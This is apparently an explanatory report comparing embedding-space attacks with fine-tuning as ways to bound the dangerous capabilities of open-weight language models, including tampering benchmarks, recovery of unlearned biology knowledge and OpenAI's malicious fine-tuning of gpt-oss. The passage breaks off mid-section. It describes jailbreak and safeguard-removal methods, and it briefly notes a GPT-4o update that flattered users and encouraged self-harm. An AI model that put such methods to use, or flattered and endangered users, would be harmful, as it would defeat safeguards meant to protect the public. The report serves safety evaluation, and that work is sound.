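An evaluator who has a model's weights can search for text prompts, optimise input vectors or train the weights, but rarely has the time or computing power to do all three thoroughly. Four studies have tried at least two of these approaches on the same models. In the earliest, a soft prompt did slightly better than fine-tuning, but in the most recent, fine-tuning was very effective and the embedding-space attack was comparatively mild. The choice of method matters because a weak one can set the upper bound on a model's dangerous capabilities too low.

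### One soft prompt and one fine-tuned model

Schwinn and colleagues compared embedding attacks with fine-tuning on Llama 2 in the February 2024 preprint of their paper. They optimised a universal soft prompt on 130 of the 520 AdvBench requests and tested it on the other 390. They also fine-tuned the model on 100 transcripts from a collection of people's attempts to get an AI model to behave badly, and tested it on the same 390 requests. They counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a success, as in the preprint's other tests.

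After 50 steps, the fine-tuned model complied with 88.8 percent of the requests. The soft prompt matched this after 30 steps and reached 93.6 percent after 90. The preprint reports that the attack needed "significantly less memory (25%)", which could mean a quarter of the memory or a quarter less.

The lead of 4.8 points amounts to about 19 requests, which is more than chance would usually produce, but the 93.6 percent success rate comes from partway through the search. By the end, the rate on the same requests was 89.7 percent with one vector, 89.0 percent with five and 66.9 percent with 20. At that point, short soft prompts did about as well as fine-tuning, and the long one did much worse.

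The fine-tuning run was also a weak baseline. The preprint describes only one run, with one group of settings and 100 examples. Those examples came from a different collection than the test requests, whereas the soft prompt was trained on requests from the same benchmark as the test. The soft prompt was trained to produce an agreeing opening, which is close to what a search for refusal phrases counts as success. The experiment therefore shows that a soft prompt can match a quick, untuned fine-tuning run at removing refusals, but not that changing the vectors can achieve more than changing the weights.

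The soft prompt did have one clear advantage, since it needed no examples of harmful replies. Schwinn and colleagues report that a single harmful request and the opening words of a reply that agrees to it are enough to optimise a soft prompt. This helps evaluators who study weapons-related knowledge, because good example answers are hard to write and risky to keep.

### Predicting how well text attacks will do

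An attack that takes little compute could be useful even if it is not the strongest, as long as it predicts how a model will fare against attacks that take much more. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested this on 33 open models in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*. They ran six text attacks, including GCG, PAIR and a set of jailbreak templates written by people. Together, the attacks produced 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, or more than 7 million attempts across all the models. The attacks counted as succeeding on a request if any of its 727 prompts drew a reply that two automated judges both classified as harmful.

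The researchers then tested the same models with three methods that need little compute: sending the harmful request unchanged, prefilling the start of the reply with an agreeing phrase, and running an embedding-space attack. They used rank correlation to measure how closely each method's ordering of the models matched the ordering from the text attacks. A rank correlation of 1 means two orderings agree completely, and a value of about 0 means they are unrelated.

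| Method | Time per request on one H100 processor | Rank correlation with the six text attacks, across model families |
|---|---|---|
| Six text attacks | 1,731 seconds | (the standard of comparison) |
| Embedding-space attack | about 5 seconds | probably 0.90 |
| Prefilling | about 1 second | probably 0.79 |
| Plain request | about 1 second | 0.94 |

The paper reports figures of 0.79 and 0.90 without specifying which method each belongs to. It mentions prefilling first and later calls it generally inferior to the other two, so the higher figure probably belongs to the embedding-space attack. The plain request, which involves no attack, was therefore the best predictor of the order.

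The paper's abstract can give a different impression because it reports joint results for plain requests and embedding-space attacks: a rank correlation of 0.94, a linear correlation of 0.87 and a thousandfold reduction in computation. The 0.87 probably comes from the embedding-space attack, since plain requests did poorly across model families on linear correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The thousandfold reduction applies to plain requests, while the embedding-space attack used about 1/350 as much computation as the text attacks.

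Plain requests rank models well but need a large sample. They generally succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, except on models where the text attacks almost always succeeded. If a model complies with 1 percent of plain requests, a test with 50 requests has a 61 percent chance of producing no successes, so several fairly robust models may tie at zero. With fewer than 50 requests, the embedding-space attack ranked the models better. Beyer and colleagues expect plain requests to need larger samples as models become more robust, which would make the embedding-space attack relatively more useful.

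They also trained Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers for between 1 and 300 steps and tested the resulting versions. All three low-compute methods broadly tracked the success of the text attacks as training went on. A developer could therefore use one of them to pick a promising version before running the full set of attacks. But the relationship might weaken if developers repeatedly chose whichever version looked best under the same low-compute attack.

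None of these correlations can establish an upper bound. Write $a_m$ for the embedding-space attack's success rate on model $m$ and $t_m$ for the success rate of the best text attack. An upper bound requires

$$a_m \ge t_m \quad \text{for every model } m,$$

but halving every $a_m$ would leave both kinds of correlation exactly as they were. Suppose plain requests succeed on 0, 1 and 4 percent of cases for three models, and text attacks succeed on 30, 70 and 98 percent. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, yet the plain requests understate the danger by at least 30 points each time.

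A good correlation can still support a prediction with a safety margin. If text attacks had never beaten the embedding-space attack by more than 15 points on past models, an evaluator could add 15 points to the embedding-space attack's score on a new model. The margin would be reliable only if the new model resembled the old ones. Beyer and colleagues tested mostly small models, all from 2025 or earlier, including several versions of Llama 3 8B that they had trained themselves.

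### Models with suppressed knowledge

Che and colleagues tried text prompts, input vectors and weight changes on 65 unlearned models, all of which also started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The results of these attacks can differ widely. The table gives the percentage accuracy on WMDP-Bio for the best version from each unlearning method. The original model scored 70 percent, and guessing scores 25 percent.

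| Unlearning method | No attack | Best of five text attacks | Best of six tampering attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Circuit breakers, applied to biology | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR, designed to resist fine-tuning | 28 | 29 | 36 |
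| Pullback and project | 31 | 32 | 64 |

The text attacks added between 1 and 14 points. The tampering attacks added at least 31 points for every method except TAR, and fine-tuning was especially effective. TAR resisted them much better, but its models often had difficulty producing fluent text, so its low scores may partly reflect general damage to the models.

An evaluator who relied on the text attacks would have reported 28 percent for the circuit-broken model, although its weights could still support 66 percent. This gap is the strongest argument for testing the weights, but it also shows how loose the resulting bound can be, since no text prompt in the study brought the model close to 66 percent. That figure is realistic for a model whose weights anyone can download, but it may be far too pessimistic for one that people can reach only through text prompts. A developer who took it as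 the true risk in the second case might withhold a model that text prompts could not make dangerous.

Fine-tuning gave conservative estimates, matching or beating the best of the five text attacks on all but one of the 65 models. Che and colleagues make no such claim for the embedding-space attack, but its success correlated with that of the text attacks. Correlations with AISI's private attack were weaker, and they single out only two methods that still correlated clearly with it: removing some of the weights and fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text.

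Those weaker correlations matter because an evaluator wants to predict how well unseen attacks will work. The five public text attacks are an easy test because their success rates correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so anything that predicts one is likely to predict the others.

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering attacks add information to text attacks. They used the results of a few attacks to predict the highest success rate among the text attacks, and tested the predictions on unlearning methods they had left out. Allowing tampering attacks among four predictors raised the correlation between predictions and results from 0.77 to 0.83, which raised the variation explained from 59 to 69 percent. Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the text attacks' average success rate.

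The most accurate set of three predictors consisted of two text attacks and the embedding-space attack. This result provides only limited support for the embedding-space attack, because the researchers tried every possible set of three and the five best had nearly identical errors. They point out that all five contained at least one tampering attack, but so do more than 90% of the possible sets.

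Results for fine-tuning were similar when the same comparison was made on nine versions of the model, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning did better than the best of the five text attacks on eight of the nine. The exception was a model that its developers had trained to comply with everything, so fine-tuning had little to add. Tampering attacks and text attacks showed no clear correlation, though nine models are too few to rule one out.

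The researchers' limits on the embedding-space attack, described earlier, put it at a disadvantage, and a free search over more vectors might have done better. But the attack also had an advantage, because its training data was 64 multiple-choice questions from the test's own pool. The fine-tuning attacks used the text of biology papers, with no examples of the test's format.

### A benchmark for tampering

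*TamperBench* covers more models and tests fine-tuning much more thoroughly. It uses nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Six of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful material, two fine-tune it on harmless text, and one is an embedding-space attack. It scores the replies with StrongREJECT.

For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings. They discarded any trial that lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, by more than 10 points, then kept the remaining trial with the highest harmfulness score. Averaged across the models, the six harmful fine-tuning attacks scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and three scored above 0.8. The researchers describe the increases from the embedding-space attack on models with 7 to 8 billion weights as comparatively mild.

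The researchers limited the loss of accuracy because fine-tuning can ruin a model. When they picked the most harmful-looking version of one defended Llama 3 model without that limit, it scored zero on MMLU-Pro, down from 40 percent. Such a model may write text that a judge rates as harmful, but is unlikely to help anyone carry out a difficult project. An embedding-space attack can't cause lasting damage of this kind, since removing the soft prompt restores the original model exactly. The limit is approximate because the researchers measured accuracy on only 140 questions, which gives a standard error of about 4 points at 40 percent accuracy.

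Fine-tuning can also miss the worst case and make a defence look stronger than it is, as two versions of *TamperBench* show. In the earlier version, one attack used 64 harmful examples, and three others hid a small share of harmful examples among harmless ones. After harmful tampering, a model protected by a defence called Triplet still refused 38 percent of harmful requests, compared with 15 percent for the undefended model. The later version used 1,350 examples, all of them harmful, and allowed longer training. The defended model's refusal rate then fell to roughly 10 percent, about the same as the undefended model's.

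### Why the earliest and latest studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between Schwinn and colleagues and *TamperBench* comes from how much effort each put into fine-tuning and embedding-space attacks. Schwinn and colleagues describe one fine-tuning run on 100 examples and report the soft prompt's results from partway through its search. *TamperBench* tried 40 runs for each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, but used a single fixed configuration for the embedding-space attack because each run required so much compute.

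Choosing the best of 40 trials can raise a method's score substantially. If scores from different settings follow a bell curve with an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of 40 will average about 0.82. An equally good method tried only once would average 0.60 and look much weaker. Reporting the best trial is reasonable for a worst-case estimate, since attackers can tune their methods too, but it makes a comparison misleading when only one method is given many trials.

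The studies also measured success differently. In the tests on Llama 3.2, an embedding-space attack removed nearly every refusal but produced few replies that judges rated as harmful. Such an attack would rank ahead of most fine-tuning runs if success were measured by searching for refusal phrases, but well behind them if the score depended on the quality of the answer. The models differed too, since the first comparison used only Llama 2, from 2023.

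Studies also disagree about which method takes more compute. Schwinn and colleagues found that the embedding-space attack took less than fine-tuning, while *TamperBench* reports that it took seven to eight times as much as a fine-tuning run. Che and colleagues counted 600 forward and backward passes through the model for their embedding-space attack and between 1 and 16 for fine-tuning, although each fine-tuning pass could process many examples at once.

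The most likely explanation for the reversal is the number of soft prompts. The preprint used one soft prompt for all 390 test requests. The attack in *TamperBench* follows Schwinn and Geisler, who optimised separate vectors for each request. The computation it needs therefore grows with the number of requests, while a fine-tuned model can answer any number of them without further training. If the computation reported for the attack covers all 313 requests in StrongREJECT and is the same for each, the attack would need less computation than fine-tuning for up to about 40 requests.

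None of these studies compares fine-tuning with an unrestricted embedding-space attack at equal effort. A fair test would give both methods the same number of trials and the same computing time, choose their settings on one group of requests and score them on another, and use the same judge for both. It would also compare fine-tuning with a universal soft prompt and, separately, with vectors optimised for each request. The existing evidence supports fine-tuning as the better choice for a worst-case estimate, but doesn't show how much of its lead would remain in a fair test.

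### Why changing the weights can achieve more

There are theoretical reasons to expect some of that lead to survive. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, but most of the attacks above use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which is much cheaper. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $d$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. The number $r$ is called the rank, and it is small. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, which together hold $2dr$ numbers. (In practice, a fixed constant also scales the product.)

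A rank-16 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 131,072 numbers, compared with almost 16.8 million in the matrix itself. A soft prompt of 20 vectors with 4,096 numbers each has 81,920.

| What the attacker adjusts | Numbers to set |
|---|---|
| Soft prompt of 20 vectors | 81,920 |
| Rank-16 adapter on one matrix | 131,072 |
| Rank-16 adapters on four such matrices in each of 32 layers | 16,777,216 |

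One adapter on one matrix therefore has more adjustable numbers than the soft prompt, and adapters throughout a model of this size have about 200 times as many. But the count matters less than how the model uses the numbers, and it can't be the whole explanation, because a soft prompt of 32 vectors would have exactly as many as the single adapter.

An adapter changes how the model processes every token, and the change depends on the token. For example, a rank-1 adapter with $A = (1, -1)$ and $B = (0, 2)$, written as a column, adds $B(Ax)$ to the output for an input $x$. For $x = (3, 1)$, $Ax = 2$ and the adapter adds $(0, 4)$. For $x = (1, 3)$, $Ax = -2$ and the adapter adds $(0, -4)$, so the same weights shift the two outputs in opposite directions.

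A soft prompt can influence other tokens only through attention, the step in which each position collects information from earlier ones. The work by Petrov and colleagues on the limits of prompts and trained prefixes starts from this fact. In an attention layer, position $i$ gives each earlier position $j$ a raw score $s_{ij}$, and the layer turns these into shares that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}.$$

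A trained vector placed in front of the text adds one more term to the sum at the bottom. This shrinks the shares of all the other positions by the same factor, so for any two ordinary tokens $j$ and $k$ the ratio

$$\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{ik}} = \exp(s_{ij} - s_{ik})$$

stays the same. If the trained vector takes a share $\lambda_i$ of the attention, the layer's output changes from $o_i$ to

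$$o_i' = (1 - \lambda_i)\,o_i + \lambda_i v,$$

where $v$ is the information the layer reads from the trained vector. The attacker can choose $v$ and influence $\lambda_i$. So the soft prompt can weaken what the layer already collects and push the output in a fixed direction, but it can't make the layer collect different information from the text.

Suppose a position gives 80 percent of its attention to one word and 20 percent to another. If a trained vector takes half of the attention, the two words get 40 and 10 percent, still a ratio of four to one. An adapter on the matrices that produce the attention scores could reverse the ratio, giving the second word 80 percent. A task that requires the model to compare words in a new way may need such a change.

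The limit is strict only for a single layer. The push from the soft prompt changes the vectors that enter the next layer, which can change the scores there too, and in a model with dozens of layers such indirect effects can occur many times. In the coin-flip experiments of Genewein and colleagues, soft prompts did very well on one task but fell short of weight training on another, which is consistent with a partial limit.

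This theory suggests that embedding-space attacks are more promising for overcoming refusals than for difficult tasks. A chat model can already answer questions, so a push in a suitable direction may be enough to make it comply. Knowledge that unlearning has disrupted may be harder to reach this way if the model can't use it without processing the question differently. The theory doesn't predict how often that happens in practice.

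### Stronger access does not guarantee a stronger attack

Full fine-tuning could in principle reproduce any soft prompt. Training can change the embedding table, so an attacker could pick 20 tokens that the test never uses and replace their embeddings with the 20 optimised vectors. Typing those tokens would then give the model exactly the same input as the soft prompt. As long as there are enough unused tokens, the best achievable scores must satisfy

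$$S_{\text{text}} \le S_{\text{emb}} \le S_{\text{weights}},$$

where $S_{\text{weights}}$ is the best score after any change to the weights. LoRA usually leaves the embedding table alone, so this argument doesn't cover it.

As with soft prompts, the inequality concerns the best possible attack, and a real one may fall well short. Developers can widen this gap by training a model to resist a particular method. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests three open-weight models with between 1 and 9 billion weights, including one with a safeguard meant to destroy the model's abilities under harmful fine-tuning. The attacks, which needed no training, either combined a malicious system prompt with a prefilled reply or erased the model's internal direction for refusal. Harmful replies increased substantially, and safeguards designed to withstand fine-tuning remained brittle.

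An evaluator who had tried only fine-tuning on such a model could have reported a ceiling below what someone could reach with a text prompt and control over the start of the reply. A model's resistance to one method, even one that requires more access, is weak evidence of its resistance to another. This also applies to embedding-space attacks, although the study doesn't include one. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing prompts, internal vectors and weights before releasing a model.

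Che and colleagues provide some evidence that a varied set of attacks need not be very large. Three underlying factors accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the success of their 11 attacks across the 65 models. Attacks that worked in similar ways tended to succeed on the same models, while the harmful fine-tuning attacks had patterns of success that differed from those of the other attacks and from one another. One attack from each family should therefore reveal more than several text searches of the same kind, at least for models descended from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

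### Teaching and revealing

Fine-tuning can teach a model new things, which complicates any claim about what a released model can do. With enough data and computing power, an attacker could train a model to do whatever a network of its size can learn. The score would then reflect the training data as much as the original model. A fine-tuning result therefore means little without a description of what the model trained on and for how long.

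The clearest evidence that fine-tuning can reveal knowledge a model already has comes from training on text that doesn't contain the answers. In one attack, Che and colleagues updated the weights once, using 64 passages about harmless biology with at most 512 tokens each. For six of the eight unlearning methods, accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose by more than 25 points, which is roughly 300 more correct answers. A single update on at most about 33,000 tokens of harmless text can't plausibly have taught the model 300 facts about hazardous biology.

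Some of the gain may have come from recovering the ability to take multiple-choice tests. Always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent on this version of WMDP-Bio, while these models scored 24 to 32 percent before the attack. A model could therefore gain 14 points or more without recovering any knowledge of biology. This can't explain the scores of around 65 percent that the best tampering attacks reached, but the jump after one update still overstates how much knowledge came back. A test with written answers would better separate recovered knowledge from test-taking ability.

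How quickly a capability appears during fine-tuning is also evidence of whether the model already had it. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues improved only slowly, although they trained on more than 9,000 times as much text as the single update above used, all of it about the hazardous subjects. A capability that returns after one step on unrelated text was almost certainly in the model already, but one that takes thousands of steps on the relevant subject to appear probably was not. Speeds between these extremes are harder to interpret, because a model that knows a subject's background will also learn the rest faster.

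Demonstrations give more ambiguous results when they cover the subject being tested. Researchers know that a password-locked model had the ability before they trained it, but an ordinary model that improves after several hundred demonstrations could have learned from them. As with soft prompts, researchers can roughly separate learning from existing knowledge by using a comparison model that lacks the knowledge. If the model under test rises from 30 to 70 percent and the comparison model rises from 30 to 45 percent, about 15 of the 40 points are probably due to teaching and the other 25 to knowledge that the first model already had.

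Like fine-tuning, soft prompts can add information that the model lacked, as the answer-forcing experiments showed, unless the target output used to optimize them leaves out the answer. Fine-tuning on harmless text also avoids this problem, and Che and colleagues found that it restored a great deal of suppressed knowledge with very little training.

The importance of the difference between teaching and revealing depends on who will have access to the model. If people can only type prompts to it, any score that relies on new knowledge from fine-tuning overstates the danger, so an evaluator should restrict the training to harmless or unrelated material. If anyone can download the weights, attackers can teach the model too, so evaluators have good reason to train it on the dangerous subject themselves, as OpenAI did before releasing its gpt-oss models. Even then, the relevant measure is how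 much further an attacker gets by starting from this model than by training one that is already available.

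## Decisions to release open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot control how people use them, and a determined attacker will use the strongest method within their means. The highest score such an attacker could get from the weights therefore matters for the decision, as does the marginal risk of the release, which is how far that score exceeds what the attacker could already get from other models and tools.

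### Marginal risk and irreversibility

Let $A_b(m)$ be the highest score on a dangerous task that an attacker with budget $b$ can get from model $m$, and let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of models already available. The increase due to a new model is

$$\Delta_b = A_b(\text{new}) - \max_{m \in \mathcal{O}} A_b(m).$$

A comparison between a new model and the best existing model should allow the attacker the same effort on both. Suppose the new model scores 52 percent after fine-tuning and the existing model scores 50 percent without it. The release seems to add 2 points. But if the existing model would reach 55 percent with the same fine-tuning, the release adds nothing on this test.

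An evaluation may need a larger attack budget than the attacker it is concerned with would have. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes four groups, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to teams with resources like a developer's. The skilled groups can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download. An evaluator worried about novices therefore has to consider what experts might do for them.

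Release is also irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people already had copies. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads a month. Before releasing weights, a developer therefore needs an estimate of the worst case that will remain valid as people invent new methods.

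### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assume an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

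The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general scientific ability. The researchers then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity.

The biology version of gpt-oss learned to search the web while answering specialist questions, including those in WMDP. Early tests had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The researchers therefore had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into existing protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

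The researchers trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. The model had a command line and a web browser, with sites that contained solutions blocked.

For comparison, they tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and a version of o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the threshold for serious new dangers in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

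OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and the study by Wallace and colleagues give these results for the biology version:

| Test | Score of human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple choice on hands-on knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (most common answer) | Between the two |
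| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median) | Below the median |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the 80th percentile |

The released model scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it outscored the experts on that test, but additional training did not bring it up to their level at debugging protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

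Fine-tuning helped less in cybersecurity. On professional-level challenges, the improvement was within the margin of error, and the score stayed 3 points below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Most of the failures happened because the model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or abandoned promising approaches too soon, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. Three other ways of improving its performance each added at most 4 points.

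Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

### How the results entered the decision

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI also decided that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because another open model already scored about as well on most tests.

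The second answer depended partly on timing. According to OpenAI, the main open model it used for comparison was at first DeepSeek R1-0528, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat in SecureBio's assessment. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the process, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned model. Releasing the same weights therefore carried a smaller marginal risk at the end of the assessment than at the start.

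The first answer relied heavily on protocol debugging. METR (2025), an independent evaluator that reviewed the methods, notes that o3 was close to the High threshold and had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, with ProtocolQA the exception. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so a score near 42 percent has a standard error of almost 5 points. The comparison with experts on TroubleshootingBench used 52 questions, so its standard error is more than 6 points. A model could fall a few points below the experts on either test by chance.

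### Why fine-tuning suited the task

OpenAI would probably have learned little more from an embedding-space attack. Such attacks are usually used to overcome refusal, and the released model refused substantially on only one of the four biology tests and never on the cybersecurity tests. The other scores depended on skills such as searching the web, finding errors and managing a long task. An attack optimised to make the model begin its answer by agreeing does not train these skills.

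Zhang and colleagues showed that soft prompts can improve a model's performance on long tasks, but training them this way requires examples of successful attempts. An attacker with such examples and a budget of millions has no reason to adjust only a few input vectors when they could train the weights.

Embedding-space attacks would be more useful for a model that refused most test questions, or one whose developers claimed to have removed its knowledge. Even then, someone with the weights could also fine-tune the model, so an evaluator would need to test both methods.

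### Objections to OpenAI's estimate

The fine-tuning may not have produced the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They also acknowledge that more elaborate supporting software has helped models in other studies. An attacker could also train the model on the biology documents that OpenAI filtered out before training. The model card describes its biology tests as probing the model's upper limits, but says the capture-the-flag scores are probably lower bounds.

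The researchers partly address the missing documents by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on about twice as much of the relevant biology data. The two did about equally well on biology, so restoring the missing data may not easily improve gpt-oss's performance. But the models differ in other ways, and the researchers did not retrain gpt-oss on the missing documents.

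A second objection is that the researchers did not fine-tune the three rival open models, so they compared the worst case for gpt-oss with something milder for the others. This probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it is, which strengthens the claim that its marginal risk was small. It does not support the separate claim that the model was below High.

That claim is hard for outsiders to check. METR asked for clear criteria for High, and OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and was limited to recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reports adopting 9. METR judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of the six most urgent. The exception was the request for clear criteria.

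METR also notes that the threat model omits the case where a biology company does major retraining for legitimate reasons and then publishes the new weights. The resulting model could be more capable than anything OpenAI's imagined attacker would produce. METR's review did not cover this case.

Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger thezvi observes that Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, while gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion and uses roughly 5 billion for each token. The smaller model fits on a single high-end graphics processor. Thezvi is unsure whether this matters for malicious use, and Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the factors they did not measure. How easy a model is to run plausibly matters more for an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts than for one who needs a single answer.

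The hardest objection to answer is that small marginal risks can add up over successive releases. Suppose open models score 50 percent on some test, the danger threshold is 60 percent, and each new release adds 3 points. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the fourth release reaches 62 percent. thezvi argues that OpenAI's reasoning allows this to repeat. Wallace and colleagues share the concern and recommend also considering absolute risk, which OpenAI did by testing against its High capability threshold. That safeguard works only if every developer applies a similar limit.

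thezvi opposed the release, mainly because competitors could learn from the model's reasoning, but considered fine-tuning tests mandatory for open models and gave OpenAI credit for running them. The same post reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who led the password-lock experiments, estimated about a 25 percent chance that the model would in hindsight count as High. Greenblatt still thought that releasing it made the world safer on balance. A 25 percent chance that the model was misclassified is a large risk for a decision that can't be undone, so this view depends on the benefits being large too.

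### Assessments of other open models

Few developers have published comparable tests. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025. Only the gpt-oss documents described tests of the model under tampering. Some other developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

In 2026, some developers described more cautious ways of releasing weights. Z.AI, a Chinese company, let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model under controlled conditions, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines, an American developer, describes a similar policy in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It proposes stages such as monitored access through an interface and fine-tuning on its own servers, with each stage as open as the evidence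 supports. It argues that the stages have to move quickly, or what defenders learn from them will be out of date. It also notes that its models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, are not the most capable available.

It is hard to establish whether any of these releases relied on an embedding-space attack. Tse and colleagues describe the GLM-5.3 release but don't specify the testers' methods. Public tools for such assessments tend to work by changing the weights or internal vectors. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only LLMs*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, removes safeguards by fine-tuning or by suppressing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. *TamperBench*, however, includes an embedding-space attack.

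### What the 2026 proposals ask for

The framework by Tse and colleagues is among the most detailed proposals. Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, wrote it with Z.AI, which has a commercial interest in open release. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers treat capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before publishing weights. They also recommend testing other changes, such as pruning, model editing and merging with other models, and giving auditors full access to the weights.

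The framework would set lower danger thresholds for open models than for hosted ones. A company that hosts its model can monitor users and block accounts, so it can tolerate a somewhat more capable model. The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for maliciously modified versions | Publish the weights |
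| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further safeguards | Release in stages or to approved users |
| Red | The model crosses a line the framework treats as unacceptable | Suspend the release |

In their framework, Tse and colleagues write that tampering tests provide "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behaviour than ordinary tests. This claim is too strong if they mean a guarantee, since even the best tampering tests have sometimes scored below text attacks. They are more convincing when they say that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open models and that developers should report this uncertainty.

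The framework also recommends the most intensive testing when a model exceeds the best closed models, and lighter measures when it is well behind them. This saves effort, but a model that trails the closed models can still be dangerous if they are dangerous too. The closed models may also be monitored in ways the open one is not. The framework's zones reduce these problems somewhat because they depend on absolute limits. Because small increases can add up across successive releases, the framework recommends periodic reviews of the total increase.

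Casper and colleagues ask for a standard set of tampering tests that goes beyond fine-tuning, and for research on which attacks are redundant, since running them all is impractical. They also question whether resistance to fine-tuning provides much protection. A model may withstand thousands of training steps, but those steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, though researchers don't yet know how big.

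In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) had already proposed that developers open models in stages, based on demonstrated safety. They warn that one company can publish, after minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A staged release by one developer does little to limit overall risk if a competitor publishes an equally capable model at once.

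### The case for open release

Safety research depends heavily on open weights. Embedding-space attacks need gradients, so most experiments testing them as a way to bound dangerous capabilities have used openly available models. Schwinn and Geisler, for instance, could correct the success rates reported for circuit breakers because they could attack the same models.

Open release also lets people check a developer's claims without its permission. METR had to submit its review of gpt-oss to OpenAI for approval and removed one passage at the company's request, but did not change its conclusions. Researchers who download the weights don't need this approval. OpenAI also chose not to directly train gpt-oss's written reasoning, partly so that others could study how well such reasoning reveals misbehaviour.

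Some research questions can only be answered by training a model further. For example, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* asks whether filtering dangerous material out of the training data reduces the help a model can give, and notes that researchers with fine-tuning access can measure this directly.

Open weights also have benefits outside research. Hospitals and other organisations with confidential data can run an open model on their own machines, and communities can adapt one to languages that large companies neglect. Security teams can use open models to look for flaws in their own systems without sending code to an outside company. Open weights also spread control of the technology beyond a few firms. Özcan and colleagues report that the code-sharing site GitHub hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before. They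 acknowledge that direct evidence of the economic effects is limited.

Staged access can preserve some of these benefits by letting vetted researchers study a model on the developer's servers and giving security teams early access. But the developer then decides who qualifies and what they may do, which weakens independent scrutiny. Withholding weights therefore still sacrifices some benefits, and a developer should weigh that loss against the marginal risk of release.

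### Combining the two methods

Suppose a developer sets a danger threshold, then runs an embedding-space attack and a serious fine-tuning effort on the same model. Each method succeeds if it raises the model's score above the threshold.

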